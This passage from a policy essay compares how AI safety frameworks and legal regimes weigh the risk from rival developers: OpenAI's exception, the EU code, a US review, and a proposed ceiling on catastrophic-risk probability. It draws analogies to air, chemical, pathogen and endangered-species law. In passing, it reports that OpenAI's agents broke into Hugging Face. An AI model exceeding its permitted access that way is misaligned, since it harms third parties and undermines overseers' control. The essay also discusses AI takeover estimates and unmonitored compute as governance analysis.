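Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. An obvious objection is that the exception lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standard. The fourth condition limits this only slightly when the other developer has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could then greatly reduce its own and still be the more protective of the two.

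The conditions prevent some kinds of race. The exception applies only after a competitor has released something, so OpenAI can't invoke it over a rumour about a foreign laboratory. Two companies that followed the same rule also couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. But a third company that ignored the rule could still lead both to lower their safeguards.

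The third condition matters most, and it is hard to apply. OpenAI would have to show that misuse would have happened anyway with the competitor's system, and that a second poorly protected model would not add to the danger. It might be able to show this for misuse but not for accidents, which don't shift from one model to another. A small reduction in an already vague standard is also hard to measure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, calls the safeguards standard for High capability "super vague" because a reader can't tell what level of assurance would be enough.

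OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and its Astra model had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, when it declared Astra its first Critical model (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also paused some training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

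OpenAI says that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. Its leaders have since proposed common capability limits so that companies that take more precautions don't fall behind, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, though OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories' scores on this measure are hard to compare. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

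### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, lets developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must decide in advance what would make a severe risk acceptable, usually by defining tiers of capability. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and may not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable.

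The code allows comparison with other models, but for a narrower purpose than Anthropic's or OpenAI's policies do. A developer can skip some checks, such as outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests of dangerous ability, apart from negligible differences, and must not create materially different ways for the risk to occur. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which it will usually have only for its own models and for those with published weights.

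A competitor's model can't be a reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable. The comparison therefore saves work on models that are probably safe, but gives no credit for being slightly safer than a dangerous one. One gap is that a model already on the market when the code appeared can be a reference even if it never went through the code's full assessment.

Benefits are not among the code's criteria for accepting a risk. They may still have an indirect effect, since developers set their own risk tiers and a company that valued its model highly might set them leniently. Following the code's procedures also doesn't guarantee that the remaining risk is low enough. METR (2025) wrote an example safety framework based mainly on the code and said it did not believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

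Developers may also keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models covered by the AI Act, and notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also deals with some legal duties in separate documents. To find out whether a rival's behaviour can weaken a company's legal duties, a reader needs to check the legal document as well as the better-known policy.

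### The American review and the June suspension

The American voluntary review gives officials up to 30 days of early access to a model, but the developer doesn't need their approval. The testing framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell what result would lead officials to object, or whether benefits or Chinese progress would count. They also can't tell whether officials test a model more strictly if its developer plans to publish the weights. Stricter testing would make sense in that case, because the review may be the last chance to find a fault before the model can no longer be recalled.

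In June 2026, the government used a different power, an export control, to suspend Anthropic's two models. The suspension followed a series of phone calls between officials and company executives. *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души*, a Bulgarian account of reporting by Politico, says that this made people in the technology industry fear losing access to their technology on an official's whim.

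The suspension left Americans as well as foreigners without the two models for 18 days. The direct harm may have been small for many tasks, because customers could use the next best model. The suspension also did longer-lasting harm, because a business that expects its supplier's model to be withdrawn without notice may use it less or pay for a backup, and foreign customers have a reason to choose a supplier outside American control.

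Anthropic's draft bill would make a similar order much harder to issue. It would require the Commerce Department to go through a judge and expressly forbid other departments and officials to stop a model's development, deployment or internal use. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the aim is to let Commerce block models that combine dangerous capabilities with insufficient safeguards. Calvin thinks the bar for the government is enormously high. None of the incidents reported in the summer of 2026 caused mass deaths or $1 billion in damage, although the bill tests what a model could foreseeably do next rather than what it has done.

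### A ceiling set by the American lead

The AI Futures Project has proposed a ceiling on catastrophic risk that depends on rivals. Several independent assessors with inside access would estimate the chance that each American company's work will cause an existential catastrophe in a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require every company to stay below the ceiling, which it would set at the level the United States could achieve alone without losing its lead to China. The government could lower the ceiling if China adopted similar rules, or raise it if China accelerated.

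In the AI Futures Project's example, development takes 18 months, and the chance of a permanent AI takeover is 75% at full speed and about 40% with the ceiling in place and the United States still ahead. Gan later borrowed these figures. For three companies, the project converts the 40% to a risk of roughly 1% per company per month.

The post doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. A 40% chance of catastrophe means a 60% chance of getting through all 54, so the risk in each is:

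1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.94%

That rounds to 1%. The table shows how the total changes with the assumptions, if every company-month carries the same independent risk.

| Companies | Months | Risk per company per month | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 2.5% (full speed) | 75% |
| 3 | 18 | 1% | 42% |
| 3 | 18 | 1.5% | 56% |
| 3 | 30 | 1% | 60% |
| 6 | 18 | 1% | 66% |

The fourth row is a problem for the proposal because slowing down is one of the main ways to meet the ceiling. If companies took an extra year, a 1% monthly limit would no longer keep the total near 40%, and the government would need a limit of about 0.6%. If more companies joined, it would also have to lower the limit or set one total for all of them to share.

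The third row shows that if the government raised the limit by half a percentage point because China had sped up, the chance of catastrophe would rise by 14 points. That might be justified if a Chinese lead were more dangerous still, but the government would have to make that case. If China had the same rule, each country could cite the other's loosening as a reason for its own.

The proposal sensibly leaves the question of rivals to the government, which has intelligence agencies to judge China's progress and applies the same limit to every company. The assessors judge only the company they are assessing, so a single developer can't win an exception by citing competition from China. Benefits don't count towards the limit, although a company that could show its work was safe would be free to move faster.

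The scheme depends on estimates that hardly anyone makes today. AI Futures Project points out that METR's assessment of several companies contains no numerical estimates of risk. The group also expects companies to press assessors for low figures, and warns that a government could use such subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked.

### How small additions become a large risk

Before turning to the problem of accumulating risk, it helps to set the texts side by side.

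| Text | How a rival can change the result | How benefits count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | The promises to delay apply only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all relevant competitors are careful | The company explains whether they justify the risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A careless release by a competitor can lead to lower requirements, under four conditions | Not part of the test for adequate safeguards |
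| EU code of practice | A reference model with acceptable risk can reduce the number of checks | Not among the criteria for acceptance |
| US voluntary review | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| AI Futures Project, risk ceiling | The government can loosen the ceiling if China accelerates | Not counted |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both leave room for the argument that a model adds little to existing risk, but small additions can accumulate. Suppose a reviewer approves any model that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the existing risk of a catastrophe. If ten developers apply in turn, each with a model that adds exactly 0.2 points, the reviewer approves all ten and the risk rises by 2 points. With an additional ceiling of 0.5 points on the total increase, the reviewer would have to stop after two models, because a third would bring the increase to 0.6.

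OpenAI's exception could gradually loosen its requirements in the same way. The company must find that an adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, but its published conditions don't specify whether to compare the new requirements with the original ones or with ones it has already relaxed. If it uses the relaxed ones, several adjustments could each add little risk but together increase it meaningfully.

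Marginal tests have a good defence. A reviewer can change only the risk that depends on the decision. If ten similar models are already on sale, refusing an eleventh may protect hardly anyone, and it may be unfair to a developer who has done nothing worse than the first ten. Refusal can also increase the danger if the model has better safeguards than the one its customers use instead. The simple sum also assumes that people keep using the old models. If each new model drew users away from older ones and so removed 0.15 points of risk, ten approvals would add only 0.5 points.

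This defence justifies looking at the change in risk, but not ignoring earlier changes. One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed, as Anthropic does in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts whom a team would have needed with only the best AI models of 2023. Releases since then, by Anthropic or anyone else, don't make the next model look less dangerous. But a fixed baseline gradually stops showing what refusing approval would achieve. A reviewer can avoid this by using the fixed baseline to track the total change in risk and a present-day baseline to judge the current decision.

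A ceiling on the total is a firmer limit, but it favours whoever applies first. In the example, the first two developers use up most of the room, and a third with a more valuable model gets nothing. If the reviewer can withdraw old approvals, the third model could replace one of the others and leave the total at 0.4. If foreign models counted, a reckless release abroad could fill the ceiling and block every domestic model without making anyone safer, so the ceiling should cover only models that the reviewer can refuse or withdraw. For an international body, that would include every member's models.

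## Ways to write these risks into a standard or keep them out

A legislature that sets a ceiling on risk must also decide how to handle claims by a developer or minister that refusal would be more dangerous than approval. Existing safety laws do this in four ways. Some require reviewers to ignore such claims, some let reviewers weigh them with everything else, some have reviewers refuse first and consider an exemption afterwards, and some let a political body take the decision away from the reviewers.

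### One application

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer asks to release a model that would add 1.0 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and the ceiling on added risk is 0.5 points. If the reviewer refuses and the developer spends a year on safeguards, the model will add only 0.4 points. The year's lost benefits are worth 0.1 points, and refusal would raise the risk from rivals by 0.4 points. Expressing lost benefits in the same unit as catastrophe risk is contestable, but it allows the figures to be added together.

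| Decision | Risk from the model | Added risk from rivals | Lost benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Refuse for a year | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The model fails an absolute test because its risk of 1.0 is above the ceiling. Waiting a year avoids 0.6 points of risk, so lost benefits of 0.1 alone cannot justify approval. Adding the risk from rivals brings the total harm from waiting to 0.5, so the model still fails a full net test by 0.1. Approval would be the better choice only if refusal raised rival risk by more than 0.5.

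### Keeping costs out of air quality standards

The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set limits on air pollutants that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), companies and several states argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the agency should also consider what the limits would cost, because closing whole industries would impoverish people and damage their health. The Court agreed that this could happen but held unanimously that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets the limits.

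Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that cost was only indirectly related to health and "full of potential for canceling the conclusions" that the EPA drew from direct health effects. He reasoned that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted the agency to count cost. Counting the risk of rival development in an AI standard raises the same worry, because a high enough estimate of the risk from a foreign programme can outweigh any test result.

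Justice Stephen Breyer, in a separate opinion, gave a further, practical reason for the exclusion, which was that Congress wanted strict limits to force companies to invent cleaner technology. Opponents of the 1970 rule that cut car emissions by 90% had warned that it could destroy the industry, but carmakers met much of the target with the catalytic converter. Breyer also thought that estimating the cost of technology not yet invented would lead to long arguments that might never be resolved. Similarly, a developer who cannot win approval by citing China has more reason to work on the safeguards that would bring the risk down from 1.0 to 0.4. But it is much less certain that developers can invent those safeguards on demand than it was that carmakers could invent emission controls.

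Breyer wrote that the EPA may still compare health risks even though it may not consider costs, because a rule that harms health more than it helps does not protect the public. His example was the lower court's order to consider any protection that ozone gives against skin cancer. If an AI law excluded only "costs" from the review, a developer might therefore still be free to argue that the review should count a rival's model as a safety risk. A legislature that wants to exclude the risk from rival models should say so explicitly in the law.

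Regulators also consider costs at later stages of American air regulation. States can weigh expense when they choose which factories must cut emissions and how. The EPA can give some areas up to ten years to meet a limit after designating them as failing it, and the 1970 law let the agency waive deadlines for plants that had no adequate controls available and whose operation was essential to public health or welfare. In 1981 Congress allowed steelmakers up to three extra years. These forms of relief make a strict limit more tolerable. Refusing to approve an AI model takes effect at once, so anyone who copies the exclusion of costs needs to provide other relief, such as a quick second review after the developer improves the safeguards.

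If reviewers followed this design, they would refuse the invented application now and could approve it in a year. They also could not quietly lower their estimate of the model's risk out of worry about a rival. The Court noted that proof that the EPA had secretly considered costs would be grounds for striking down its limits.

### Letting reviewers weigh dangerous pathogen research

In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund research likely to make pathogens that could cause a pandemic more contagious or deadly. It required expert reviewers to consider benefits as well as risks. A project had to meet eight criteria, including that its potential benefits to society justified its potential risks, and that there was no feasible, equally effective and safer way to answer the same question.

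Another criterion was that the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic. This resembles the claim that a rival would build a model anyway. If a virus might evolve naturally, scientists who create it first may learn how to prepare for it. But unlike natural evolution, a rival developer can speed up in response to a laboratory's progress or steal its results.

The framework gave reviewers no common unit for comparing the benefit of a vaccine with the harm of a laboratory escape. Its criteria were public, but the department did not publish its reviews, so outsiders could not check how the criteria had been applied. In 2019 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected that the department had approved influenza experiments without explaining why the benefits justified the danger. The framework covered only research that the department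 funded, so a privately funded laboratory could do the same experiment without this review.

The White House issued a broader policy in 2024, which kept the comparison of risks and benefits and gave universities and other research institutions more of the work. The day before the policy was due to take effect in May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also suspended federal funding for the most dangerous experiments in the meantime, and told agencies to stop paying for such work in countries such as China and Iran. A political decision thus replaced case-by-case review with a general halt. An AI developer could also face such a halt if the public lost confidence in the reviewers' judgment.

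Reviewers with this power would refuse the hypothetical application because they estimate the risk of refusing it at 0.9 and the risk of approving it at 1.0. The result is fragile, because they would have to approve the application if they raised their estimate of the increase in rival risk, the figure they know least about, from 0.4 to 0.6.

The requirement to look for a safer alternative is more useful than the sum. Suppose reviewers let only the maintainers of important software use the model during the year. This adds 0.05 points of risk, but the maintainers repair enough security holes to halve the increase in rival risk. The total is then 0.75 points (0.45 for the model, 0.2 for rivals and 0.1 for lost benefits), which is better than either approval or refusal. The model's own risk also stays below the ceiling, so reviewers who had to ignore rivals could choose the same option if the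 law allowed conditional approvals.

### Refusing first and exempting particular uses

The main American chemicals law separates the finding of danger from the reasons for tolerating it. After Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, the EPA had to decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk. If it does, the agency must regulate it until the unreasonable risk is gone. The agency considers costs when it chooses how to do that. Under section 6(g) it can then exempt a specific use of the chemical for any of three reasons:

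- the use is critical or essential, and no feasible safer alternative is available;
- compliance would significantly disrupt the national economy, national security or critical infrastructure;
- the use has a substantial benefit for health, the environment or public safety compared with the alternatives.

The EPA must publish its analysis and set a time limit for each exemption. When it banned most uses of the solvent methylene chloride in 2024, for example, it gave NASA a ten-year exemption for emergencies in which no feasible safer substitute was available. A comparable AI exemption might let hospitals do cancer research with a model that had been refused approval, but it would work only if the developer could keep others from using the model.

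Under the security ground, the agency must find a significant disruption, but it need not find that the disruption is worse than the danger from the chemical. In the invented case, an official could reasonably call a 0.4-point increase in rival risk significant and grant an exemption, even though refusal is still better by 0.1 points. An AI law should require the official to compare the rival risk with the danger from the model.

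The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, can require a comparison of benefits and risks. A company that wants to keep using one of the most hazardous listed substances must apply for authorisation. It can show that it adequately controls the risk, but this option is not available for some substances, including those with no known safe level. Otherwise, the company must show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that there are no suitable alternatives. One expert committee assesses the risks, another assesses the benefits and alternatives, and the European Commission decides. Every authorisation has a review date.

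EU courts have enforced the burden of proof that REACH places on applicants. The Commission authorised certain uses of lead chromate pigments in 2016, although Sweden and others argued that safer pigments were already available. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2019 because the Commission had not properly established that alternatives were lacking, and the EU's highest court upheld that judgment in 2021. If doubt about alternatives remained after the inquiry, the applicant had not met its burden. Under the same rule, a developer who claimed that only immediate release could protect hospitals from a rival's model would fail if giving software maintainers early access might also protect the hospitals.

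REACH also lets member states exempt substances in specific cases where defence requires it. That is tolerable for a paint or solvent that an army uses on its own bases, but a similar clause for AI would let one government accept a risk of catastrophe on behalf of all the others.

### The override in the Endangered Species Act

American law on endangered species began with an absolute rule. Federal agencies had to ensure that nothing they authorised, funded or carried out was likely to jeopardise a protected species, a duty still in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation*. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that this duty applied "whatever the cost" and stopped a Tennessee dam that was more than 80% complete, to save a small fish, the snail darter. Less than five months later, Congress created a committee of senior officials who could grant exemptions, according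 to Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption* (2026). An absolute AI standard might face the same pressure the first time it blocked a popular model, and a legislature may write a worse exception in a hurry than it would have written in advance.

The committee is nicknamed the God Squad because it can let a species die out. Under its ordinary procedure, members must find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and that it matters to a region or the nation. They must also require measures to reduce the harm. The committee granted only two exemptions this way, in 1979 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). It refused to exempt the Tennessee dam, but Congress then allowed the dam through a separate law.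 The 1992 exemption, for logging in Oregon, did not survive a lawsuit, according to Grist's *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered species protections in the Gulf of Mexico*.

A separate clause requires the committee to grant an exemption whenever the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. Nobody used it until March 31, 2026, when the committee met for about 15 minutes and exempted all federally regulated oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico that recent official reviews had covered. Environmental groups had been suing to protect wildlife, including the Rice's whale, of which about 50 remain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that disrupting production would help America's adversaries, and that the country could not "allow our own rules to weaken our standing", as Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in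 the Gulf*.

This is the argument from rival development, applied to oil. Hegseth had some reason to worry about lawsuits, because a court had struck down an earlier wildlife review in 2024 and the industry warned that a gap before the next one could halt or seriously slow its work. But officials finished the new review in time to avoid a gap. In their complaint, published by Earthjustice, the plaintiffs object that the finding rested on what a court might do and gave no evidence that drilling and wildlife protection were incompatible. A sound estimate would have multiplied the damage from a shutdown by the chance that the lawsuits would cause one.

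The committee decided that none of its ordinary criteria applied once the Secretary had made his finding, according to the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026). The act does not define national security. The committee noted that protective measures already in the drilling programme would continue. The exemption lasts as long as the activities do, which the Congressional Research Service says can include the projected 40-year life of a lease issued as late as 2029.

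Opponents have struggled to get a court to examine the finding. A federal district court in Washington dismissed three challenges because only appeals courts can review the committee's exemptions. The dismissed claims included one against the security finding itself, according to RTTNews' *Court Dismisses Challenge To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026). Environmental groups had also petitioned the appeals courts but later withdrew. The remaining appeals case, brought by oil and gas interests, is about whether the committee can require protective measures as a condition of an exemption. The Fifth Circuit is due to hear it on January 6, 2027, according to Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026).

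The exemption also ended a lawsuit in which environmental groups challenged the government's 2025 review of how drilling affects wildlife. A court in Maryland dismissed the case in June because the exemption had made the review legally irrelevant, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision* (2026). If an AI law worked the same way, an override would both permit a dangerous model and stop anyone from testing in court whether reviewers had measured the danger correctly. The law should therefore let people challenge the reviewers' finding even after an override.

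The chemicals law contains a similar power alongside its detailed exemptions. Under the U.S. Code's *National defense waiver*, the EPA must waive any requirement of that law if the president determines that national defence requires it, but the agency must keep a written record of the basis for the waiver. Careful exemption criteria achieve little if an official can avoid them by using another clause.

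### When an override changes the result

The designs lead to different decisions on the invented application partly because different people decide and partly because the law asks them different questions.

| Design | Comparison the law requires | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Risk of 1.0 against a ceiling of 0.5 | Refuse |
| Reviewer weighs benefits only | 0.6 avoided by waiting against 0.1 lost | Refuse |
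| Reviewer weighs benefits and rivals | 0.6 against 0.5 | Refuse narrowly |
| Exemption, with a comparison | 0.6 against 0.5 | Refuse narrowly |
| Exemption for any significant security harm | Whether 0.4 is significant | Possibly approve |
| Override on a minister's finding | None | Whatever the minister decides |

An override can improve on the reviewers' decision if the political body knows more than they do. Suppose an intelligence agency has learned that refusal would raise rival risk by 0.7 points, not 0.4. Total risk is then 1.2 points under refusal and 1.0 under approval, so a minister who permits the model makes the better choice.

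A minister can also reach that decision by counting only harm to the country's own people. If half of the 0.6 points of avoidable risk would fall on foreigners, and all the losses from refusal would fall at home, the national comparison is 0.3 against 0.5. Approval then looks right for the country although it is wrong for the world. The minister may have every fact right, so better intelligence would not correct the decision.

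### Members and outsiders

An international body can remove some of the risk from rival developers instead of estimating it. Suppose 0.3 of the 0.4 points of rival risk comes from developers in other member states and 0.1 from developers in non-member countries. If the body would refuse the other members' models too, only the 0.1 remains. Waiting then adds 0.2 points, including the lost benefits, and avoids 0.6, so an application that narrowly failed a national review now fails by a wide margin.

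The body can ignore its members' programmes only if those members obey it. If it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that they would carry on in secret, it should add back a third of 0.3, or 0.1, which brings the harm from waiting to 0.3 points. Refusal is still clearly better here, but with weak inspections most of the rival risk would return. The AI Futures Project warns about "dark compute", meaning chips outside the agreement that nobody monitors. It expects international agreements to allow years and possibly decades of slower development, whereas the United States could gain about a year by acting alone.

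The standard has to count rival development by non-members, because the approval body cannot refuse their models. Non-members' gains in power count too. Shifts in power between members largely cancel out, but a non-member's lead could threaten every member, so a body that answers to its members could reasonably give it weight. Non-members would call this a cartel, and they would have a point if the body had never offered them fair terms for joining.

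If the body counts danger from AI development in non-member states, a company that expects refusal could move a research team to one of them, then cite that state's progress as a reason for approval at home. The body should leave out any outside danger that the applicant or its partners helped to create. It should also ask whether members can slow outside development more easily by withholding chips or improving their own security against theft.

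Published proposals for international AI regulation mainly put pressure on outsiders. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries and restrict exports of the inputs needed to build AI. The same year, Lewis Ho and colleagues described several possible institutions, including one that would spread the benefits of advanced AI to countries that could not develop it themselves. Together, these proposals address rivalry and lost benefits across the whole system, but they leave open how much an outsider's progress should count when reviewers decide on a single model.

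The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined similar measures with exemptions. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid for poorer members to switch to other chemicals. Members could ask the others to approve critical uses that had no feasible alternative. American farmers used the pesticide methyl bromide under such exemptions for about a decade after its general phase-out in 2005, although the permitted amounts fell sharply. The protocol shows that a treaty can survive exemptions that other members approve and keep reducing. But one exempted AI model might do far more damage than a few extra tonnes of pesticide did.

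### Secret evidence and convenient claims

The best evidence about an outsider may come from a spy or an intercepted message, and the government that holds it may be unable to share it without losing the source. Other members then have to trust a state that may want the model approved for commercial reasons. They have reason to be cautious, because in 2003 the United States used intelligence to argue to the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, and inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

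The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, partly solves this problem by checking the intelligence it accepts from governments against its own inspections and other sources. An AI body could similarly check a secret report against chip sales, satellite pictures of data centres and tests of the outsider's released models. It could let a few cleared experts from different countries read the original evidence and publish only whether it supports the claimed increase in risk. The experts should also see any evidence that the outsider is slowing down, since a government that wants approval will probably not volunteer it.

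Outside review can expose a security claim as a pretext but may not stop a powerful state from acting on it, as disputes at the World Trade Organization show. The organization's rules let a country restrict trade when it considers this necessary for its essential security interests, in circumstances such as war. Russia argued that nobody else could review its use of this exception against Ukraine. In 2019 a dispute panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had invoked the exception in good faith. Russia still won the case because the emergency was real. In 2022 panels ruled that American steel and aluminium tariffs did not qualify for the exception, but the United States rejected the rulings and kept the tariffs.

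### Safeguards for exemptions and overrides

Whoever wants an exception should have to prove the claim that justifies it. The developer would usually have to prove claims about benefits, but the government sponsoring the application should have to prove claims about rivals, because a developer has little reliable information about foreign programmes and much to gain from alarming reports. In the invented case, the government would have to show that refusal probably raises rival risk by more than 0.5 points. This rule will cause some wrongful refusals, since evidence of a real threat may arrive too late. It suits cases where the model's danger is well established and the rival's response is a guess, but it would be harder to defend if both were guesses.

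Published reasons let others compare one claim with the next. If a government says in March that refusal would end its six-month lead, and in September that the lead was always secure, other members can ask what changed. Secret material can stay in a restricted annex, but the government should publish the size of the claimed effect and the alternatives it considered. Publication alone is not enough, as the Gulf exemption shows. The order is public, but no court has yet ruled on whether the finding behind it was justified.

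Every exception should also expire unless the body renews it, because a threat from an outsider can disappear within months if the outsider's project fails. The Gulf exemption is a poor example because it could last decades longer than the war officials cited to justify it. Letting an exception expire can't undo the publication of a model's weights, so a temporary security claim should never justify publishing them.

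A second, higher ceiling could limit how much risk any override may permit. If it were 0.8 points, the invented model, at 1.0, would still be refused whatever the minister claimed about rivals. This protects against false alarms, but if refusal really would raise rival risk by 0.7, the body would have to accept a total of 1.2 points instead of 1.0. The higher ceiling is worth having if members think that false or exaggerated claims will be more common or more harmful than true claims that large. It should also apply to the combined risk of all the models permitted by override, or a series of exceptions could exceed it.

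States that lose benefits need help as well as an explanation. Richer members could pay for access to approved models, or fund clinical trials and hospital equipment where a shortage of these limits what a new model can achieve. If this replaced half the lost benefits in the invented case, the harm from waiting would fall by 0.05. A state that fears coercion wants different help, such as early repairs to its networks or a promise of joint defence. Either kind of help reduces the actual harm from refusing approval and weakens the case for leaving the body.

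### What precautionary and security-driven states would accept

Precautionary states would be most comfortable with reviewers who ignore rivals and apply a firm ceiling, though they might accept some exceptions. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that the EU's version of the precautionary principle compares the costs of regulating with the costs of failing to regulate. Under REACH, European governments can also accept a hazardous use for a limited time if the applicant proves the need. Precautionary states would probably reject a clause like the one behind the Gulf exemption, because a single foreign minister could use it to impose a risk on their citizens.

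Security-driven states would object that a firm ceiling would restrict them while outsiders keep building. In a version of this argument, Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the long-term chance of catastrophe, since authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. They add that powerful AI in the right hands might prevent a war or a pandemic. They oppose a licensing system like the one for drugs, but want governments to spend heavily on the expertise, information and legal powers they would need if strict regulation became necessary. That preparation would also help an approval body, which cannot judge claims about rivals without its own experts and sources.

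These states would probably accept the same ceiling for everyone if inspectors could verify that their main rivals obeyed it. They would be much less willing to let other governments decide what counts as a threat to their security. They might also resist the higher ceiling, because it would bind them in the emergency they fear most.

As a compromise, reviewers could leave rival development and wider benefits out of their finding, and a political council could then grant exceptions. The council would consider only development by non-members and proven cheating by members, and each exception would need a large majority that included states other than the applicant's allies. Precautionary states would get an independent finding and a say in any exception. Security-driven states would get a lawful way to respond to a non-member, though they might lose the vote. If every great power had a veto,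 rivals could block each other's exceptions, which would please the precautionary states but probably keep the great powers from joining.

No voting rule can stop a state from leaving a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A government that is sure a refusal to approve a model endangers it can leave an AI treaty in the same way, and would then be free of both the inspections and the ceiling. Precautionary states may therefore prefer a narrow exception, which keeps the model under review, to a strict rule that drives the developer's country out of the treaty.
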